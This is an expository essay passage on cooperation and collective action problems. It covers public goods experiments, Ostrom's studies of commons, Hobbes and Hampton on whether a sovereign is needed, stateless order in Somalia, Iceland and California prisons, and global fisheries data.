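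Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, provide the best evidence of how widely these results apply. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game at once, including the size of the group (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the cost of punishing and whether players could chat. They ran 180 versions of the game, each with and without punishment, and used the last 20 to test predictions based on the first 160.

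Punishment raised giving from 73 to 80 per cent of the players' money. The starting level is high for such games, probably because many of the groups could talk or began with their money already in the pot. But punishment also destroys money. On a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody gives and 1 is what they earn if everybody gives everything, punishment lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first set of games and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second. The second drop could be due to chance.

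The effect of punishment varied widely around the averages. In the second set, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one version of the game and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another. The best predictor of its effect was whether the players could communicate. Whether longer games made punishment more or less useful also depended on communication. It is therefore a mistake to treat the results of Fehr and Gächter's game as a general law, or to conclude from the average that punishment doesn't work.

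### Talk and fines on a laboratory commons

Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner built a commons in the laboratory for *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). In each round, eight people each had 25 tokens to put into a safe investment or a shared pool. As on the pasture with five herders, the return on each token in the pool fell as the total rose. The researchers recorded how much of the greatest possible profit from the pool each group earned:

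| Rules | Share of greatest possible profit | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | (none) |
| One discussion | 55% | (none) |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | (none) |
| Fines without talking | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, after which the group chose to use fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking helped a great deal, although agreements were not binding and players could still gain by breaking them. The players used their discussions to work out the best joint plan, promise to follow it and scold anonymous members who had broken it.

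Fines without discussion left groups worse off than no fines, because people overused them and some punished in revenge. Groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines rarely had to use it. The results count against Hobbes's claim that agreements are worthless without a power to enforce them, though they also show that enforcement helps. But eight students in a room can discuss the problem much more easily than a thousand meadow owners, and none of the students could take the others' goods.

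### Mistakes, preferences or habits?

People who cooperate when defecting pays more may have misunderstood the game, or they may care about something besides their own money. They may also be following habits that serve them well among people they will meet again.

People cooperate partly because they misread the incentives. James Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, estimated that about three quarters of his participants cooperated, and that half of these were confused about the incentives while the other half understood them and gave out of some form of kindness. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko had people play repeated games against robots, and most made choices that were worse for them whatever they cared about. Kindness can't explain this, because a robot has no use for money. *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality* (2024) describes public goods games with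 bots that always cooperated, where only some players knew about the bots. The results showed a genuine bias towards helping, but neither kindness nor confusion could account for the whole pattern.

Confusion can't explain why, in the prison study, most students who moved second gave up money to cooperate when their partner had cooperated, because they already knew what their partner had done. Nor does it easily explain why people who will never meet again pay to punish. Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025), in *Unrewarded Cooperation*, found high cooperation in a game where neither move paid more than the other. They ruled out friendly names for the moves, collusion and undue optimism about others as explanations, but a standard model of concern for other people's payoffs fitted the result. But when they changed the payoffs, cooperation fell in a way that the model couldn't explain, and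 they had to generalise the model. Binmore warned against fitting preferences to behaviour in this way.

Differences between countries give some support to Binmore's own explanation, that people bring norms from daily life into the laboratory. *Homo cooperans* reports that beliefs, norms and preferences all influence cooperation, and that their importance varies with a country's history and culture. Players also stop cooperating where it doesn't benefit them, as he predicted. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates, cooperation in single encounters falls from 43 per cent in the first game to 10 per cent in the fifteenth. Their earlier *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* found the same decline in repeated games too short for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

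That decline may also happen because conditional cooperators stop cooperating when they keep meeting defectors. Andreoni's earlier *Why Free Ride?* (1988) helps to separate this explanation from learning. After ten rounds of a public goods game, he told the participants that they would play again. Giving had fallen steadily, but it jumped when the new game began. Participants who had merely learned that they earn more by keeping the money would have had no reason to start giving again.

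## Is a sovereign needed?

Groups in the laboratory can often sustain cooperation by talking and by fining members who cheat. Hobbes and Hardin doubted that promises and appeals to conscience could sustain it where people's lives or livelihoods were at stake. Both proposed coercion. Hobbes wanted everyone to obey a single ruler or assembly, while Hardin wanted rules agreed to by a majority of the people affected.

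### The case for coercion

In his reply to the Foole, Hobbes assumes that mutual promises bind nobody in the state of nature if each side may reasonably fear that the other will cheat. He explains in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that whoever keeps their promise first "does but betray himself to his enemy", unless some power can compel both sides.

Hobbes rejects several arrangements weaker than a sovereign in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*. A small alliance gives no security, because a few extra men on the other side are enough to encourage an attack. A large crowd gives none either if its members all follow their own judgement, since they get in one another's way. A commander who leads them for one war keeps them together only while they have a common enemy. Hobbes thinks bees and ants can live together without a ruler partly because each serves the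 common good by following its own inclinations, so they have no collective action problem.

Hobbes writes that covenants without the sword "are but words". His solution is for everyone to covenant with everyone else to give up the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, on condition that the others do the same. The ruler can then use their combined strength to frighten all of them into keeping the peace.

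Hardin similarly says that nobody tries to stop bank robbers by appealing to their sense of responsibility. Most of his examples are milder, such as parking meters, which let drivers park all day but make it increasingly expensive.

The public goods game shows how such a charge works. With four players, 10 each and a doubled pot, a player who keeps the money always ends up 5 ahead. Any fine of more than 5 therefore makes giving the dominant move. With a fine of 6, the payoffs are:

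| Others who give | Player gives | Player keeps, no fine | Player keeps, fine of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 19 |

All four players now give, nobody pays the fine, and each has 20 instead of 10. Even purely selfish players would vote for this rule, and they could spend almost 40 between them on enforcing it and still be better off.

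Coercion works only if somebody can see who is defecting, and the fine has to be larger if the enforcer misses some defections. If he notices only one in ten, the fine must be more than 50, twice what a lone defector has at the end of the game.

### Who creates the ruler?

Somebody also has to collect the fine, which raises the second-order problem again. Taylor points out that this problem arises whether officials or neighbours do the punishing, so any system of sanctions presupposes that people have solved another collective action problem. This is especially awkward for Hobbes, because the covenant to obey a ruler is a promise about the future, and he holds that such promises are void until a ruler exists. *Hobbes's Social Contract* (2018), a set of Pomona College lecture notes, adds that Hobbes barely explains how the covenant gives the ruler actual force.

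The second-order problem can be easier than the first, however. Suppose the four players can hire a guard who makes sure that everyone gives, which raises what each of them has from 10 to 20. He starts work once two players have paid him 6 each, and he never returns the money. A player's final holding is then:

| Others who pay the guard | Player pays | Player does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 |
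| One | 14 | 10 |
| Two or three | 14 | 20 |

Paying is the better move when exactly one other player pays, so no move is dominant. This is Bovens's voting game, and two of the players may well pay. If the guard charged only 8 in total, one player would gain by hiring him alone, which would make the group what Olson called "privileged". But if 500 people out of a thousand had to pay, one payment would almost never decide whether the guard was hired, and everyone would be tempted to leave it to the rest.

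In *Critical Notice*, a review of Jean Hampton's book on Hobbes, Zenzinger sets out the dilemma Hampton faced. If people are rational enough to cooperate, she must explain why they are at war, and if they can't cooperate without a ruler, she must explain how they can cooperate to create one. Hobbes comes close to this dilemma himself in chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, where he writes that if a great multitude could observe justice without a common power, then so could all mankind, and nobody would need a government.

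Hampton's answer is that people who can't keep the peace every day may still be able to choose a ruler once, because that is a different game. When most people already obey a ruler, anyone who holds out must face their combined strength, so even a short-sighted person will submit. Before that, people disagree only about who should rule. Pomona College's *Prisoner's dilemma and coordination games* illustrates the disagreement with two candidates called Charles and Oliver. If the favourite is worth 3 to each player, the other candidate 2 and no ruler 1, the game looks like this:

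| | Column backs Charles | Column backs Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Row backs Charles** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row backs Oliver** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Once both players back the same man, neither has a reason to change, so nobody needs to enforce the choice. But their disagreement over whom to back can still leave them without a ruler. If neither gives way and both choose at random, in equilibrium each backs their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then back different men 5/9 of the time and average 1.67 each, less than the 2 that either could have had by giving way.

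Hampton suggests that people could choose a sovereign through a series of ballots. Everyone votes for himself in the first round, and then people move their votes to candidates with a better chance, until somebody has a majority. Mikelman (2014), in *Electing the Leviathan*, adds that voters would choose a likely winner they disliked over a favourite with no chance, because failing to agree means war.

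Mikelman also discusses the political theorist Russell Hardin's view that people are so nearly equal that it hardly matters who rules. If voters believed this, Mikelman argues, they would support whichever candidate promised them the most, and a lottery would be a cheaper way to choose. Ballots make sense only if some candidates would govern better than others, and Mikelman thinks Hobbes accepted this.

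A new ruler also needs people to catch dangerous criminals. Everyone wants them caught but would rather somebody else took the risk. Hampton replies that this isn't a prisoner's dilemma either, because people may prefer to help when the others are one person short, as in the example of the guard.

Zenzinger's main objection is that the short-sighted people whom Hampton blames for the war could not choose a sovereign. They ignore later gains, but bargaining and repeated ballots require people to give something up now for a later result. Only far-sighted people, whom Zenzinger calls prudent, could do this, and a population with enough of them would have no war to escape.

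Zenzinger asks whether any mixture of short-sighted and prudent people would suit Hampton's argument. He assumes that a prudent person cooperates if three times the chance that her partner will cooperate is greater than the chance that he won't. Her partner cooperates only if he is prudent himself and recognises that she is. To find the chance that he won't cooperate, Zenzinger adds the chance that he is short-sighted to the chance that he fails to recognise her. This counts some partners twice and produces probabilities above 1, some as high as 1.4.

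With that mistake corrected, prudent people cooperate once their share of the population, multiplied by their chance of recognising one another, is more than 1/4. If they recognise one another 70 per cent of the time, they are at war only while they make up less than 36 per cent of the population, and if they do so half the time, the limit is 50 per cent. So unless they recognise one another less than half the time, the prudent people who need a ruler are a minority, and they would have to impose him on everyone else. The correction strengthens Zenzinger's objection, because his own figures allowed for a prudent majority that needed a ruler.

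This is less damaging to Hobbes than to Hampton. Hobbes says that a few people who act together can easily subdue a disunited crowd. He recognises a second way of founding a commonwealth, in which a conqueror spares the lives of people who submit. That explains how a government could arise among people who can't keep agreements, but it no longer shows that they would all choose to have one.

### Is the ruler worse than the war?

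A ruler who can take 6 from a defector can take it from anyone. Subjects who have 20 each are better off with a ruler as long as he leaves them more than 10, so he could take almost half of what they have. If he takes more than half, getting rid of him is another collective action problem.

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people who have no common judge to appeal to are in the state of nature. An absolute monarch accepts no judge between himself and his subjects, so he thought they remain in the state of nature with him. Locke compared people who accept such a ruler to people who protect themselves from foxes by letting lions eat them.

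Hobbes expected complaints of this kind and answered that the harm governments do is slight compared with the miseries of civil war. But as Taylor objects in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, Hobbes never weighs the two. He assumes that everyone prefers peace under a government to war, however much harm the government does them.

In *The failure of Hobbes's social contract argument* (1987), Hampton remarks that readers rarely finish *Leviathan* as convinced absolutists, and she takes this as a good sign that the argument fails. She accepts Hobbes's premises for the sake of argument but denies that absolute rule follows from them. One of her reasons, explained in *Hampton's justificatory strategy*, is that Hobbes's own psychology and ethics give everyone a right of self-defence that they can't surrender. Subjects must then judge for themselves when the ruler threatens their lives, and so when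 to stop obeying him. Because his power depends on these judgements, it isn't absolute. Zenzinger reports that Hampton also finds a weaker theory in Hobbes, in which the ruler is the people's agent.

These arguments count against an absolute ruler but not against every kind of enforcement. Hardin knew that administrators can be corrupted and asked who would watch them. He answered that people would have to invent "corrective feedbacks" to keep them honest, but he didn't say what these might be.

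Beryl Crowe, in a 1969 reply to Hardin, described how regulators often end up serving the people they regulate. Public anger leads a government to set up an agency, and the public then feels reassured and stops paying attention. The well-organised groups that want to exploit the resource keep up the pressure, and eventually the agency protects their interests and even recruits its staff from them. This is what one would expect from Olson's argument about small and large groups. Crowe also thought that a state can't keep control by force if about a tenth of the population actively resists, unless it is prepared to commit genocide. If so, coercion itself depends on most people obeying willingly.

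Taylor goes further and argues that governments help create the need for themselves. Hobbes treats people's preferences as fixed, but Taylor thinks that living under a government changes them. People who leave disputes, clean streets and the care of the sick to officials get less practice in cooperating and see less of it around them. States have also broken up the small communities in which people could most easily regulate one another. Taylor compares the state to an addictive drug because the more of it people have, the more they need.

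His main evidence is Richard Titmuss's study of blood donors. In England and Wales the donors were nearly all unpaid volunteers, and from 1948 to 1968 the supply of blood kept pace with a steep rise in demand. In the United States only 9 per cent of donations in 1967 were purely voluntary, and there were serious shortages. Shortages were worse in Japan, where 98 per cent of the blood was bought and sold.

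This comparison doesn't support Taylor's claim about the state. The English volunteers gave blood to a state-run public service, while many of the American donors were selling theirs. At most, the figures are evidence that payment discourages giving. The laboratory results from 16 cities also count against his claim, because players punished cooperators more often in places with a weak rule of law. Taylor admits that his argument is rather inconclusive.

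### A village with its own rules

The strongest evidence that people can do without a ruler comes from villages that manage their own land and water. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) used detailed case studies to compare groups that had managed a shared resource for a long time with groups that had failed. For each group, she looked at who made the rules, who checked that people followed them, and what everyone stood to gain. In the groups that failed, users had wasted most of the possible profit, fought each other or damaged the resource. She strongly doubted that the successful groups had found the best possible rules.

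One of the successes is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people, which the anthropologist Robert Netting studied. Families there own their hay meadows privately but share the high summer pasture. Their written rules, which date from 1483, exclude outsiders, even those who buy land in the village. Under a rule of 1517, nobody may send more cows to the pasture than he can feed through the winter, so a family's supply of hay limits its herd. Neighbours can easily check this by counting the cows in a barn.

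In the Swiss village of Törbel, a local official fines anyone who sends too many cows to the common pasture, and the official keeps half of the money. The cattle owners meet every year to run the pasture, and those who use it owe some days of work on it. According to Taylor, the villagers have kept the common land productive for more than five hundred years. The anthropologist Tobias Haller reports that similar organisations have managed Swiss pastures and forests for several centuries, so Törbel isn't just a lucky case.

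Letting the official keep half of each fine addresses the second-order problem by giving him a selfish reason to enforce the rules. In the model with five herders, a herder gains 320 by keeping 20 animals when everyone else keeps 12. Suppose the fine is 800, of which the official keeps 400, and checking a herd costs him 20. Checking is worthwhile if the chance that the herder is cheating is more than 5 per cent, and cheating is worthwhile if the chance of a check is less than 40 per cent. In equilibrium the official checks 40 per cent of the time and the herder cheats 5 per cent of the time. If each check cost 4 instead of 20, the rate of cheating would fall to 1 per cent. Neighbours who work side by side all summer can easily check on each other, which may be why they need so little policing.

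Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, is one of the failures Ostrom describes. Crews fished from the beach with very large nets, and only a few nets could be in the water at a time. The villagers had a sensible rota that gave every net its turn in the best places. But they had no effective limit on the number of nets, and when fishing became more profitable, people bought more of them. Each extra net gave its owner a place in the rota and made everyone else wait longer, without increasing the catch. A government regulation restricted the number of nets, but officials didn't enforce it.

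Suppose the beach yields fish worth 40,000 a year, and a net costs 500 a year to keep. Twenty nets earn a profit of 1,500 each. People keep buying nets until there are 80, when each brings in only the 500 it costs and the profit is gone. The fishers of Mawelle were a small group who knew one another and could see every net on the beach, but they couldn't keep new nets out.

Ostrom partly explains the difference between such cases by distinguishing levels of rules. Operational rules determine who takes what and when. Collective-choice rules determine how people make the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who takes part in making the collective-choice rules. Rules at the deeper levels are harder to change. People with no authority to make their own rules "are stuck in a single-tier world", like the two prisoners, and can only choose the best move in a game that somebody else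 set up.

This is also an answer to the second-order problem, since groups rarely start with no rules. They can use the rules they have to make small changes, and each change may make the next one easier. Ostrom describes how companies and towns that pumped water from a basin near Los Angeles stopped overusing it when the sea began to seep in. They first formed an association, which cost little, and paid for information about the basin. They then drew up an agreement to pump less that would take effect only once the users of 80 per cent of the water had signed, so nobody risked being the only one to cut back. Like Hobbes's covenant, this promise depended on the promises of others, but California's courts could enforce it.

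### What successful groups have in common

Ostrom found eight features that the lasting institutions shared, which she called design principles:

| Design principle | What it prevents or provides |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | Newcomers can't take the gains from other people's restraint |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | Users have less reason to feel cheated |
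| A say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect | The rules can follow changes in the resource |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Somebody sees who defects |
| Penalties that start small and grow | One mistake doesn't destroy cooperation |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Quarrels don't turn into feuds |
| A government that accepts the users' right to organise | Officials don't undo local rules |
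| For large systems, small groups inside larger ones | Each person still deals with a small group |

Hofmeyr (2025), in *The tragedy of the commons revisited*, takes Ostrom's work to show that people have much more complex motives than the selfish maximisers of older theory. The experiments support this, but the design principles don't depend on it. Most of the principles reduce what people gain by defecting or their chances of getting away with it. Entirely selfish herders could therefore keep Törbel's rules, provided the official collected his fines.

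In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found good support for the principles overall. They proposed splitting three of them in two, for example by treating the boundaries of the resource separately from the boundaries of the group. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 cases of fishing, forestry and irrigation. The match between rules and local conditions, and between what people put in and what they take out, mattered for success in all three. Clear limits on group membership mattered most where the resource moves, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more where it stays in place.

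These counts are good evidence that the principles and success are correlated, but weaker evidence that the principles cause success, because people who already trust one another may find it easier to set up monitors and meetings. The cases aren't a random sample either, since researchers chose which communities to study. *The Drama of the Commons*, a survey of three decades of research, describes some histories that match Hardin's tragedy, some that end happily and many that fall in between.

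Ostrom's cases refute the claim that only private owners or government officials can manage a shared resource, but they don't show that people can do without a state. Törbel is in a country with courts, and outsiders who wanted its pasture couldn't simply take it by force. Villages like this prevent the overuse Hardin described, but they rely on an outside authority for most of their protection from Hobbes's war of all against all.

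### Order without a state

A better test of Hobbes is whether large groups can keep the peace where the state is absent or has little control. Understanding Society's *Hobbes an institutionalist?* (2009) notes that some political scientists now think people can create institutions even in a state of nature. The best-known examples come from Somalia, medieval Iceland and American prisons.

Somalia's government collapsed in 1991. In *Better Off Stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare in the government's last years with their levels in the early 2000s. Fourteen had clearly improved, including life expectancy and infant mortality, although literacy and school enrolment had fallen. Clan elders settled disputes by customary law. If a man killed someone from another clan, his own relatives had to pay compensation, which gave them a reason to restrain him.

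The comparison has serious weaknesses. The government that collapsed had been unusually brutal, so it sets a low standard. Medicine and telephones were improving throughout Africa in those years, and Somalis received aid and money from relatives abroad. Leeson also compares only the years before and after, which leaves out the war and famine of the early 1990s, in which hundreds of thousands of people died. His figures suggest that a very bad state can be worse than none, as Locke argued, but not that Somalis would have been worse off under an ordinary government.

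Iceland had a legislature and courts from about 930 to 1262, but no king, police or army. A man who won a case had to enforce the judgement himself. If he was too weak, he could transfer his claim to someone stronger, so even the poor could threaten a rich offender. The economist David Friedman studied this system in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979). The system lasted more than three centuries, but a few families gradually took control of most of the chieftaincies and fought one another, and the Icelanders finally accepted the rule of the Norwegian king.

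Friedman calculated that even in the violent last decades of the Icelandic Commonwealth, killings per head were roughly as common as in the United States of his own day. This counts against a war of everyone against everyone. But Iceland was not entirely without government, and its people ended their civil war by submitting to the king of Norway, much as Hobbes would have advised.

David Skarbek's *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014) is about prisoners in California. While the prisons were small, inmates knew one another's reputations and followed an informal code. The number of prisoners rose from about 25,000 in 1980 to more than 160,000 twenty years later, which made newcomers' reputations hard to check. Gangs took over keeping order. Each gang is responsible for its members' debts and disciplines those who cause trouble, because a fight could stop the drug trade the gang profits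 from.

Prison gangs are a poor example of order without rulers. They resemble small, unelected governments, and they extort money, divide prisoners by race and punish people with violence. They also operate inside buildings where the state provides the food, walls and guards.

Among Somali clans and Californian gangs, the whole group is responsible for what its members do. This turns a large population of strangers into a few groups that know and watch one another, so repeated dealings can sustain cooperation. Hobbes might reply that this only moves the danger to relations between the groups, where a quarrel can become a war. The last decades of the Icelandic Commonwealth support him, as do wars between states, which also have no common ruler.

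### Scale, exclusion and the sea

Barry (2010), in *David Hume as a Social Theorist*, argues that for Hume, as for Hobbes, a society needs a state once it grows beyond some small size, because only a state can solve a prisoner's dilemma with many players. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Hundreds of water users near Los Angeles reached an agreement, with help from the courts, while the small village of Mawelle failed. People can partly overcome the difficulties of size by forming small groups within larger ones, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they can overcome an inability to keep others out.

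Ocean fishing is the clearest example. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) estimates the share of the world's fish stocks that are fished sustainably. According to MSC (2026), a body that certifies fisheries, the FAO's June 2026 report put this share at 62.4 per cent, so 37.6 per cent of stocks were overfished. The share was about 90 per cent in 1974, and the previous figure was 64.5 per cent. MSC's *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026) notes that the FAO's method partly explains the fall from 64.5 per cent.

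The earlier figure comes from the FAO's 2025 review. Down To Earth's *UNOC3* reports that more than 600 experts helped to assess 2,570 stocks for the review. Larger stocks were in better condition. World Fishing reports that 77.2 per cent of the fish landed came from sustainable stocks. In the north-east Pacific, 92.7 per cent of stocks were sustainable, compared with 35.1 per cent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

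Exclusion and monitoring explain much of this difference. Since the 1970s and 1980s, coastal states have controlled fishing up to 200 miles from their shores. The north-east Pacific fisheries lie largely off the United States and Canada, which can keep foreign boats out, set quotas and put observers on ships. In the Mediterranean, many countries fish the same stocks, and none of them can limit the total catch alone. Each state there has the same incentive to overfish as a herder has to overgraze an open pasture.

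Neither communities nor states have managed deep-sea fish and migratory sharks well, and the FAO's 2025 review found both groups to be under heavy pressure. Many of these fish live on the high seas, where no village or government can exclude a newcomer and inspectors rarely see what a ship catches. International bodies set catch limits there, but the limits apply only to states that accept them. The International Whaling Commission had the same weakness. Its 1982 vote to stop commercial whaling shows that states can sometimes cooperate without a ruler, but by then most of its members had few whalers left and gave up little by agreeing.

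People can own fish privately where they can build a fence or a tank. Fish farming has grown quickly, and Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that farms now produce more than 100 million tonnes of aquatic animals a year. But ownership doesn't protect every species. Taylor notes that a rational private owner may knowingly destroy a resource if he cares little about distant benefits. If a deep-sea stock grows by 2 per cent a year and its owner can earn 5 per cent by investing elsewhere, he does best to catch all the fish at once and invest the proceeds, even though he has no rivals. A government that cares only about income would do the same.
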